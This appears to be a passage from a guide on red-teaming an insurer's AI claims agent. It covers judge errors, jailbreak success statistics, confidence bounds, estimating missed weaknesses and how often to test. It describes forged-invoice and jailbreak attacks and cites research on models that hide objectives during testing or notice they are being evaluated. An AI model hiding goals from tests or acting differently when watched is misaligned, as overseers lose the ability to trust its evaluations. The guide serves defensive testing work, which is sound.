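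A judge's false alarms matter more when an attack makes many attempts. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) had people check 6,642 replies that one automatic judge had called harmful. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 of these harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies). Some of the replies came from an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, it will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless replies, and the attack will seem to have worked.

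Even the human labellers judged only whether the model had tried to comply, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful. Their labels are a reasonable measure of the model's willingness, but not of danger. The insurer would still need the security engineer to find out whether the code works.

People should also read a random sample of the replies that the judge passed, because checking only the replies it flagged won't reveal the harmful ones it missed. If the judge passes 5,000 replies and a person finds three harmful ones in a random sample of 100, the judge has probably missed about 150.

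### When two success rates are comparable

The head of claims will want to compare this quarter's success rate with the last one. Chouldechova and colleagues say such a comparison is valid only if both rates estimate the same thing and each measures it accurately. They liken failing the first condition to a medical trial that compares survival two years after a new treatment with survival three years after the old one. AI researchers publish similar comparisons, although no doctor would accept this one.

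One study reported that its jailbreak succeeded for 89% of requests and an older method for 31%. The new method drew 392 replies to each request and picked the most promising one, while the older method got one reply. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success, as they do when an attacker retries a step in a chain. If the attempts are independent, a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 63% over 100 attempts and 98% over 392. Two suppliers could therefore correctly report success rates of 1% and 63% for the same system if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed 100.

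Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more random. At least one reply was harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had reached 88% on that model, with about 50 attempts and a different judge. Much of the apparent power of a clever attack may therefore come from trying repeatedly.

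The unit of counting can hide this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful replies to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts, so readers can't calculate from the card how often a single reply was harmful, which is what a user would care about.

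A test can be inaccurate because its requests aren't harmful in the first place. When Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten requests that a well-known study had treated as forbidden political activity, they found that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

The judge may also make different mistakes on different systems. If a judge catches a share *t* of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, the expected measured rate is *t*α + *f*(1 − α), where α is the true rate. In the paper's example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It catches more of the harmful replies from one system and wrongly flags fewer of the harmless replies from the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The insurer could easily have this problem after switching models, because the new model might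 apologise more, which could change the judge's mistakes.

To compare March with June, the insurer should therefore run the same saved attacks against saved copies from both dates, with the same number of attempts and the same judge. It should also check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each copy. This comparison covers only attacks that existed in March, so the June experts still have to try new ones.

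### What 300 failures show

Suppose the automated tool uploads 300 forged invoices and the agent pays none of them. If each had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this upper bound at about 3/*n* after *n* failures and no successes.

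A rate just under 1% would still give an attacker who sends 100 invoices about a 63% chance of at least one success. To bring that chance below 5%, the rate per invoice would have to be below about 0.05%. The insurer would need around 5,800 clean attempts to show this, which is feasible for software but not for experts.

The bound also holds only for attacks drawn the same way as the 300. If the tool varied the repair shop, the amount and the wording, the bound covers invoices that vary in those ways. It doesn't cover phone calls to a clerk, or invoices written by someone who has studied the agent for a month.

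In practice the 300 invoices may be 30 ideas in ten wordings each. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of wordings per idea and ρ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly their results are correlated. With ten wordings and a ρ of 0.1, the 300 attempts count as about 158 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1.9%. If all ten wordings of an idea always succeed or fail together, the 300 attempts count as only 30, and the bound is about 10%.

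The count is even lower when people do the testing. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each shaped by the last, has run one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial would require another person to start from scratch. For a single clean trial, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of 95%, which is too high to be useful. A clean expert round may still be good evidence, but not because of the number of attempts.

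### Estimating what the experts missed

Experts usually find something, but the insurer also needs to know how much they missed. It can estimate this by splitting its testers into two teams that attack the same unrepaired copy of the system without talking to each other. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version of this method for ordinary software, known as the Lincoln index. A code-review team leaves the flaws it finds in place, and the company counts how many of them its quality testers also find.

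Suppose the first team finds 12 weaknesses and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, which suggests that its detection probability (the chance that it finds any given weakness) is about 60%. If its 12 findings are 60% of the total, the total is 20. Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about four remain unfound.

The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. One more match would have put the total at about 17, and one fewer at 24. Someone also has to decide which findings match. Two forged reports that exploit the same unlabelled note count as one weakness, even if the documents look nothing alike.

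A more serious problem is that the calculation treats every weakness as equally easy to find. Suppose the agent has 50 weaknesses, ten easy to find and 40 hard. The first team has an 80% chance of finding each easy one and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. The second team's chances are 70% and 7.5%. On average, the first team will find 12 and the second 10, with about 6 in common. These results match the earlier ones, so the estimate is again about 20, although 34 weaknesses are still undiscovered and the first team's true average chance of finding a weakness is 24%.

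Two teams of people are likely to share blind spots like this. *STAR* (2024), a paper on steering human red teamers, notes that they tend to drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, especially if they are rewarded for harms that are easy to identify. Their attacks also reflect their experience. If neither team includes anyone who has worked in a claims office, both will probably miss what a claims clerk would notice.

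Shared instructions have a similar effect. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that the risk area named in the instructions changed what testers elicited from a model about as much as the choice of model did. Two teams with the same briefing will therefore agree more than they should, which will make the list look more complete than it is.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team knows language models and the other knows ordinary software, they may have only two findings in common, and the estimate will rise to 60. The insurer should include both kinds of expertise in each team and treat the 20 as closer to a minimum than a best guess. The estimate also goes out of date when engineers change the system quickly.

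Another way to measure detection probability is to plant weaknesses. If an engineer secretly undoes five old repairs on the copy and the testers find three, that also suggests a detection probability of about 60%. The testers will probably do worse on weaknesses nobody knows about yet, because somebody had already found the planted ones.

### What a clean round cannot prove

The more likely a round would be to find serious problems in an unsafe agent, the more strongly a round that finds none suggests the agent is safe.

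Kaur quantifies this by comparing an unsafe system that gives harmful replies at a certain rate with an acceptable one that gives them at half that rate. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the unsafe system's rate is 1%, a test of that size with no harmful replies is about 14 times as likely from the acceptable system as from the unsafe one. At 0.1%, it is only about 1.3 times as likely. The same test therefore gives strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

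The amount of evidence needed depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If an unsafe release would be a hundred times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the system is initially considered as likely to be safe as unsafe, Kaur's formula gives a requirement of 915 clean prompts for an unsafe rate of 1%, and 9,204 for a rate of 0.1%.

Kaur argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence about a system's unsafe rate than one observed failure, though many critics of benchmarks assume that a failure always outweighs any number of passes. At an unsafe rate of 1%, the clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence by a factor of 1.4, but the failure is stronger when the rate is below about 0.13%. A reproducible failure also proves that the system is capable of the harm, and a clean result can never rule out that capability.

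Kaur's argument favors skilled experts over long lists of prompts. If a campaign would break into 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptable ones, it is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable system as against an unsafe one. Learning as much about a rate of 0.1% would take about 4,400 prompts. If the campaign would instead break into 85% of acceptable systems, a failure is much less informative, because it is only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable system. The success rate against unsafe systems is the same in both cases, so a consultancy that advertises a 90% success rate hasn't shown that its clean reports are evidence that a system is acceptable.

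These percentages are hard to know. Kaur's are illustrations, and the paper says the rate for acceptable systems is especially hard to estimate. To estimate the rate for unsafe systems, Kaur recommends a positive control, which is a system known to have the weakness. The insurer's copy from before the last repairs is one. Suppose three separate teams attack that copy and all succeed. With 95% confidence, this shows only that the rate is above about 37%. If the rate for acceptable systems is 10%, a later clean result might be just 1.4 times as likely with a safe agent as with an unsafe one. The insurer would also have learned only about the kind of weakness in the old copy. Kaur's reasoning is sound, but few companies will ever run enough expert campaigns to measure the rates it requires.

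*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) concerns laws and guidelines that call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or won't escape its operators' control. It raises a problem that more testing wouldn't solve, because a model that hides an objective during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had one. In Kaur's terms, the test would succeed equally often against both, so its result would be no evidence of which one was tested. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile*, though it may still be true, if no outsider can repeat the check or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim.

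Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for more limited claims, such as how biased a system's decisions are or whether a model has a particular ability. They distinguish AI from aircraft and medical devices, which regulators approve on the strength of tests, because physics and chemistry limit how those products behave and engineers know much more about how they fail. The distinction is fair, but their argument applies fully only to a model that hides perfectly. A model that sometimes slips would leave a different record, so a long series of realistic tests would provide some evidence.

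They propose looking inside the model. They cite research in which simple classifiers, trained on a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of its deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. They admit that such methods are immature and might only produce a new kind of fragile claim, so they suggest a voluntary trial. They would largely revise their view if evaluators began to routinely catch hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

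An insurer that rents its model from a vendor can't inspect the model's internals, but it seldom needs to. It has to show that the payment software rejects any payment above $500 without a clerk's approval, not that the agent has no hidden goal of overpaying. An engineer can check this by reading the code and testing it. Seth and Sankarapu point out that such outside controls limit harm only while they work, and that some laws cover the model itself. This matters much more to a developer than to the insurer's head of claims.

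Models that recognise a test may also behave differently in use. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test covered by AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

So the audit committee should read that four people spent 60 working days on the agent and found no way to get a payment or another customer's data, rather than that "testing found no serious weaknesses". It should also read that software uploaded 300 forged invoices based on 30 ideas, that the agent paid none of them, and that nobody tested attacks by telephone.

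### A scorecard for comparing quarters

A few numbers are worth following from one round to the next. These are invented:

| Measure | Spring, 60 expert days | Summer, 40 expert days |
|---|---|---|
| Critical findings (per expert day) | 2 (0.03) | 1 (0.03) |
| High findings (per expert day) | 4 (0.07) | 3 (0.08) |
| Medium findings (per expert day) | 6 (0.10) | 6 (0.15) |
| Time to first serious finding | 3 expert days | 9 expert days |
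| Median repair time for serious findings | 34 days | 21 days |
| Repaired weaknesses that came back | 3 of 15 | 1 of 18 |
| Expert findings the automated suite had missed | 7 of 12 | 8 of 10 |

"Serious" here means rated critical or high. Total findings fell from 12 to 10, but the experts had a third less time, so findings per day rose from 0.20 to 0.25. The rate may have risen because the agent got worse, or because the insurer hired a better tester or chose a newer part of the system to attack. If the testers also look for planted weaknesses each quarter, the insurer can at least see whether their chance of finding a weakness has changed.

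Only separate, confirmed weaknesses should count toward a team's score. Otherwise, the team could raise it by reporting the same weakness five times. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar rule for automated red-teaming, counting unique validated weaknesses per unit of time and having experts check a sample for false alarms.

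AISI has used a version of the time to the first serious finding. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, its red teamers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, roughly 40 times as long. These times can be compared because AISI was looking for the same thing each time. The insurer should likewise set the same goal every round, such as obtaining any payment for a false claim, and give it to a tester who is new to the agent. A single time still depends a good deal on luck, so an increase from three days to nine is only weak evidence that the agent has become harder to exploit.

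Repair time should run from the day a tester reports the weakness until a retest confirms the repair works. Ending it when the ticket is closed would mostly measure how quickly engineers close tickets. For serious findings, testers should run the retest as soon as the repair is ready rather than wait for week 13. A weakness counts as having returned if any variant of the old attack works again, including variants the engineers have never seen.

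The last row comes from the comparison the insurer already makes before each scope meeting, when software attacks the unrepaired copy without seeing the experts' findings. The software missed eight of the ten findings, which suggests that the experts are spending their time on problems that software doesn't find. The result could also mean that nobody has updated the test suite since spring, so someone should review those eight findings before treating it as a success.

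None of these numbers should affect anyone's pay. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) cites a warning that people share less about possible weaknesses when they treat red teaming as an audit. A head of claims whose bonus depended on a low count of findings could easily keep the count down by leaving the new repair-price tool out of the scope.

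## How often to test, and a plan for the year

The insurer has so far run a round every three months, mostly because quarters are convenient for planning. Published guidance gives limited support for this interval. Several official documents mention three or six months, but mostly for automated scans or written reports rather than for people attacking a system.

### What AI guidance recommends

Microsoft comes closest to a standard, suggesting tests every quarter or half-year, adjusted to how often the agent changes. Each repeat should include the attack scenarios from the first deployment and any that the security team has collected since. A regular schedule makes sense for automated scans, which a company can run every quarter or even every night with little effort, but it isn't enough reason to have four people attack one agent for five weeks.

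AWS ties human-led exercises to each agent's risk and doesn't specify an interval. That doesn't help with budgeting, but it is probably wiser than setting the same interval for every company.

The EU's Code of Practice ties the timing of tests more to events. The European Commission describes it in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a voluntary tool that helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the AI Act. It came out on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so it doesn't bind the insurer, though the insurer can still borrow from it.

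Under that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, developers run lighter evaluations at trigger points that they choose in advance. A trigger point might be a date, a stage of development or the opening of a model to more users. Before a model goes on the market, the developer must carry out a full risk assessment. The developer must update it on learning of anything that seriously weakens the case for the model's safety, such as:

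- new abilities, or access to more tools;
- a change in how people use the model or which systems contain it;
- a serious incident or near miss, including one with a similar model;
- evidence that the earlier tests were wrong or have become outdated.

If the developer is making the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model.

In addition to responding to these triggers, developers must send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip it if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. The Code also has a lighter kind of test, because no company could spend that long on every small change.

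Anthropic similarly combines a regular schedule with event triggers. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, whether or not it has released anything. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, welcome these reports but point out that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. They also mention that California's SB-53 law requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. A reporting deadline may prompt a company to run new tests, but the company can also meet it by describing old ones.

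### Older rules for card payments and finance

Companies that handle payment cards have followed fixed testing intervals for years. In *For vulnerability scans, what is meant by "quarterly"*, the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the card industry's security standard, treats 90 days as the longest acceptable gap between scans. Companies must also fix the vulnerabilities they find within the same three months. Scans after significant changes are in addition to the quarterly ones.

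The standard allows much longer between tests by people. WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed* reproduces the rule, which requires a penetration test at least every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change. The only exception is for service providers that separate card data from their other networks. They must run a penetration test on that separation every six months and whenever they change it, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025).

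The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, official text on EUR-Lex) requires all but the smallest banks, insurers and other financial firms to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Regulators also select some firms for threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems. These firms must run one at least every three years, though the regulator can ask for more or less frequent tests. Firms that use their own staff as testers must bring in outsiders for every third test.

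Three years between tests is a long time in AI, but threat-led tests are very resource-intensive, according to *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA. The FMA also lists larger changes, incidents and upgrades as reasons to test between scheduled tests.

| Guidance or rule | Fixed interval | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3 months for high-risk agents, 6 for others | Mainly automated attack scans |
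| EU Code of Practice | 6 months | Updated reports on the most capable models |
| Anthropic | 3 to 6 months | Risk reports |
| Card standard | 3 months | Vulnerability scans |
| Card standard | 12 months | Penetration tests |
| DORA | 12 months | Any appropriate test of critical systems |
| DORA | 3 years | Threat-led tests on live systems, at selected firms |

Each of these schemes also provides for extra work between the fixed dates, but none requires experts to attack a system every quarter. A company that wants quarterly expert testing has to justify it from its own circumstances.

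### Triggers against a calendar

Harry (2026), in *How often should enterprises red team their AI agents*, argues that enterprises should test when a system changes rather than on fixed dates. A system tested in March may have changed several times by June, and any change can reopen an attack route that testers had found closed. Harry would run automated tests on every deployment and regards annual red teaming as a compliance exercise.

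*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, also objects to a fixed interval, in this case a requirement that developers report every six months on how well their safety frameworks work. It argues that such deadlines ignore the level of risk and take safety engineers away from their work to write redundant documents. The requirement seems to come from a draft of the EU's Code, whose final version sets a 12-month interval for this particular review. The objection is reasonable where nothing has changed, and the Code's exemptions partly address it.

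But triggers work only if somebody notices them. A vendor can alter a model without notice, and clerks can get into the habit of pasting customers' text into claim files without anyone recording a change to the system. An agent that hasn't changed since January can also become easier to attack in May because someone has published a new technique.

Another problem with relying on triggers is that testers miss things. If a round finds 60% of the weaknesses, the other 40% are still there. In a programme that tests only after changes, nobody looks for them again until the next change, when testers will look mainly at what is new. Calendar rounds give the experts another chance to find weaknesses in the old parts.

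If testing depends on a significant change, someone also has to decide which changes are significant, and that will often be the engineer who wants to release the change soon. With a fixed date, no one has to make that decision, and the insurer can book good testers months ahead.

Harry criticizes calendar-based testing but still recommends a deep manual exercise once or twice a year. Adversa AI's *Red teaming agentic AI* also expects most companies to end up with a mixture of approaches. It suggests periodic manual reviews for systems that change little and matter little, adding scheduled retests when change or exposure is moderate, and continuous testing when both are high.

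Harry writes for Akto, which sells continuous red teaming, and Adversa AI sells a platform for it. Microsoft and AWS also sell tools that run the tests they recommend. Consultancies, by contrast, want to sell more manual rounds. AI systems do change quickly, but the vendors' interest is a reason to be careful about concluding that a system that changes every week requires a subscription. Adversa AI itself warns that results pile up uselessly unless someone sorts them and acts on them.

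The insurer should therefore test particular changes when a trigger occurs, and also have experts re-examine the whole agent on a regular schedule.

### A simple model of the interval

The insurer can choose the calendar interval by comparing the cost of testing with the cost of leaving weaknesses open. Suppose new weaknesses appear at a steady rate of *r* a year. Rounds take place every *T* years, and each finds any given weakness with probability *p*.

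A new weakness waits *T*/2 on average for the first round after it appears. It takes 1/*p* rounds on average to find it, so there are 1/*p* − 1 further waits of length *T*. Adding these together gives the mean time to discovery:

*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

At *p* = 0.6, this is 3.5 months for quarterly rounds and 14 months for annual ones. (The insurer can estimate *p* with two separate teams or planted weaknesses.)

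If *r* weaknesses appear each year and each stays undiscovered for that long, the average number open at any time is *r* × *T*(1/*p* − 1/2). Let *h* be the expected cost of leaving one weakness open for a year, and *c* the cost of one round. The total cost per year is then:

*c*/*T* + *r* *h* *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

The first term falls as rounds become rarer and the second rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the cheapest interval:

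*T* = √( *c* / (*r* *h* (1/*p* − 1/2)) )

Suppose a round costs $60,000 (480 hours at $125 an hour) and each open weakness has a 20% chance per year of leading to a $500,000 loss, so *h* is $100,000. The cheapest interval between rounds is then about three months if eight new weaknesses appear each year, and about six months if two do.

| Interval | Mean time to discovery | Yearly cost, 8 new weaknesses | Yearly cost, 2 new weaknesses |
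|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 months | $516,000 | $399,000 |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | $473,000 | $298,000 |
| 4 months | 4.7 months | $491,000 | $258,000 |
| 6 months | 7 months | $587,000 | $237,000 |
| 12 months | 14 months | $993,000 | $293,000 |

Near the minimum, changing the testing interval has little effect on cost. With eight new weaknesses a year, testing every four months costs only 4% more than testing quarterly, so the insurer needn't worry if a round slips by a few weeks. With two new weaknesses a year, quarterly rounds cost slightly more than annual ones. An insurer with a stable agent could waste a lot of money by testing quarterly out of habit.

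If the insurer can test only every two, three, six or twelve months, quarterly rounds are cheapest when *r* is between about 4 and 12. It should test every six months when *r* is between about 1 and 4, and once a year when *r* is lower. These thresholds depend on the invented costs. For an agent that only answers staff questions, *h* might be $10,000. With two new weaknesses a year, the cheapest interval between full rounds would then be about 19 months.

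The values needn't be precise because the square root reduces the effect of errors. If the insurer's guess for *h* is four times too high, the interval will be half as long as it should be.

To measure *r*, testers can repeat each confirmed attack on saved copies of the system from earlier dates. The oldest copy on which the attack works shows roughly when the weakness appeared. If the attack works on every copy, the weakness may have been there from the start, so it shouldn't count towards *r*, which covers only new weaknesses. Most findings from the first few rounds will probably be of this kind. A weakness that became exploitable only when someone published a new technique does count, from the date of publication.

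Only weaknesses that the automated tests miss belong in *r*, since software will find the others within days. As the insurer's automated tools improve, it needs experts for a full round less often.

### Where the model goes wrong

In the model, every round is an independent chance to find each weakness, but testers repeatedly miss the same kinds of weakness. In the earlier example, ten of 50 weaknesses were easy to find, with an 80% chance per round, and 40 were hard, with a 10% chance. If new weaknesses come in the same mixture, the average chance is 24%, and the formula gives a mean of 11 months to find one with quarterly rounds. The true mean is about 23 months, because an easy weakness takes 2.3 months on average and a hard one takes 28.5.

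Holding rounds every month would cut the insurer's time to find a hard weakness to 9.5 months and triple the cost. The insurer could instead keep the quarterly rounds and bring in people with different experience. If they raised the chance of finding a hard weakness in each round from 10% to 30%, the time would fall to 8.5 months. More frequent rounds would not uncover a weakness that the usual team would never find because nobody on it thinks of telephoning a clerk.

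Slow repairs also add exposure, because a weakness remains dangerous until the engineers fix it. An average repair time of 34 days adds about $75,000 a year in exposure for eight weaknesses, and cutting it to 21 days would save nearly $29,000 of that. The delay costs the same at every testing interval, so it doesn't change the best *T* as long as the engineers keep up. If eight weaknesses appear each year and the engineers can repair only six, the backlog grows however often anyone tests, and the insurer should spend money on engineers before paying for more rounds.

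Changes also come in bursts. Suppose the insurer releases a large update every six months, and all new weaknesses arrive with it. If it holds a round straight after each update, the mean time to discovery at *p* = 0.6 is four months, which is almost as good as quarterly rounds when weaknesses arrive evenly, at half the cost. If it holds each round just before an update, the mean time is ten months. Moving the round by a few weeks can therefore shorten the time to discovery more than doubling the number of rounds.

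The size of a round is also fixed in the model. At the best interval, the total cost depends on *c*(1/*p* − 1/2), so the insurer can use this number to compare rounds of different sizes, with lower being better. A $60,000 round that finds 60% of weaknesses scores 70,000. So does a $20,000 round that finds 25%, if it is run at its best interval of about a month. The two plans are equally good by this measure, but the small round would have only about 160 hours. That is enough to attack a new tool, but probably too few for a long attack chain and certainly too few to prepare a fair test of the clerks. This is a reason to keep the large rounds and add small ones when something changes.

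### Four quarters for the claims agent

The claims agent changes often and pays out money without a person's approval, so suppose that *r* is about eight and quarterly rounds make sense. Each round has 480 hours for testing, and the insurer could divide them like this:

- 100 hours for a common core, which stays the same all year;
- 260 hours for the quarter's main theme;
- 80 hours for whatever the testers notice on the way;
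- 40 hours for changes that can't wait for the next round.

The common core makes results comparable across quarters. A tester who is new to the agent gets 40 hours to obtain any payment for a false claim. Another 30 hours are for goals that the automated tool refused to pursue. The team spends 20 hours redrawing the map of data and authority and checking whether the list of assumptions still holds. The last 10 hours are for planted weaknesses.

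| Quarter | Main theme | What the next quarter uses |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | New classes of attack | The assumptions that proved false |
| April to June | Attack chains | False statements that can reach a clerk |
| July to September | Deception of staff and system together | Repaired screens and procedures |
| October to December | Retest by a new outside team | A new list of assumptions |

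New classes come first because the later rounds build on them. For example, a forged report that the agent accepts in February may look like a small problem until the testers follow it through to a payment in the second round. The insurer should also hold its day with the garage owner and the other outsiders in the first quarter, since their ideas are more useful before the team has settled on its own.

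The second round should begin with the AI agents' search of the test copy and re-examine the flaws that earlier teams considered unexploitable. During that round, the insurer has to start preparing the third, because the staff representative and the lawyer need time to review the plan.

The third round tests the clerks, the agent and how they rely on each other. The social engineering specialist will need more than the usual two days a week, and the expert in ordinary software can do less. The insurer should postpone the unannounced part if a big storm fills the queue, because the test would make honest customers wait longer. Real attackers may well prefer such a week. To study that risk without deceiving anybody, the team can read the records of the last storm and count how often clerks skipped the call back to the customer.

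In the first three rounds, the insurer replaces one tester at a time. In the fourth, all three outsiders are new, but the fraud investigator stays because the new team would otherwise need a week to learn how claims work. The new testers should have the system's documents and code from the start, but not the year's findings. After three weeks, they read the earlier reports and spend the remaining two weeks attacking the repairs. If they find several serious weaknesses in the first three weeks that were already there in spring, the old team missed more than the scorecard suggested.

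An insurer subject to DORA could probably count this round towards its yearly duty to test the claims system. The round wouldn't qualify as a threat-led test, which must take place on live systems and follow a separate procedure.

### Changes that can't wait

The trigger list has to include how much testing each change needs. If every edit to the agent's instructions required the experts, they would have no time for other work, and the engineers would soon stop reporting edits. Harry lists changes to the model, the system prompt, the tools, the data sources, the permissions and the guardrails. The EU Code adds incidents elsewhere and new evidence about old tests. According to Adyen's *Vulnerability scans are required at least once every three months*, the card industry counts any change in how account data flows or where a company stores it as significant. The claims agent also needs a trigger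 for changes in the clerks' work.

| Trigger | When to test | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Edited instructions or filter settings | Before release | The automated suite, and an expert only if a test fails |
| New model version | Before release | The full suite with the hidden variants, then two expert days on old chains |
| The vendor changes the model without notice | Within a week of discovery | The same |
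| New tool, data source or permission | Before release | A new map, then three to five expert days on the new route |
| Higher payment limit, or one check fewer | Before release | A two-week round of its own |
| Incident or near miss, here or at a similar company | Within two weeks | The same attack on the test copy |
| A new class of attack becomes public | Within two weeks | One expert day, then the automated suite |
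| New approval screen or a new team of clerks | Before it starts | An open walk-through with the clerks |

Experts are generally needed when a change lets someone's data or claims move through the system in a new way. Adding a sentence to the instructions rarely does this, but adding a tool that looks up repair prices does, because a garage may be able to influence the prices.

The insurer can detect the vendor's unannounced changes by having software ask the system the same few hundred harmless questions every night. If the answers shift noticeably when nobody at the insurer has changed anything, someone should call the vendor.

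Suppose that in August the insurer wants repair shops' own AI agents to send estimates directly to the claims agent. This new data source arrives in the middle of the round on deceiving staff, so the testers use the 40 reserved hours for a first look before release. If they find that a shop's agent can get its own words recorded as the insurer's, the release has to wait. They can then attack the connection more thoroughly in the fourth round, where it will be new to everyone.

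### When to change the interval

A full round takes 13 weeks from scoping to retest, so the insurer can't simply hold one every two months. If it confirms more than about 12 new serious weaknesses in a year, it should add small rounds of one or two weeks, aimed at the parts that change most. It should also add these small rounds for a while after a real attack succeeds.

Letting the agent do more may also require more testing. Suppose the head of claims wants to raise the limit for automatic payments from $500 to $2,000, and this would quadruple the cost of an open weakness. The cheapest interval between tests would fall from three months to one and a half, and the combined yearly cost of testing and exposure would double, from about $470,000 to $950,000. She can compare this increase with the savings in clerks' time, and may decide to keep the $500 limit.

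The insurer should be slower to lengthen the interval, because one quiet round can easily be luck. If weaknesses appear at random at a rate of eight a year and the programme has been running for some time, testers find an average of two new ones per quarterly round, and none in about one round in seven. Two empty rounds in a row would happen less than 2% of the time at that rate, compared with about 37% of the time at a rate of two a year. Two empty rounds are therefore fairly good evidence that the rate has fallen, provided the testers still find as many of the planted weaknesses as before.

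Before it moves to six months, the insurer should also check that:

- no serious finding is still open;
- the automated tools find most of what the experts found in earlier rounds, when they get the same goals;
- no large change to the agent or the clerks' work is due in the next six months.

The automated suite and the trigger list stay in place whatever the interval between expert rounds. If a new tool arrives or an attack succeeds, the insurer returns to quarterly rounds at once, without waiting for two bad results. If serious findings from the last round are still open when the next one is due, the insurer should run only the common core that quarter and give the rest of the money to the engineers.
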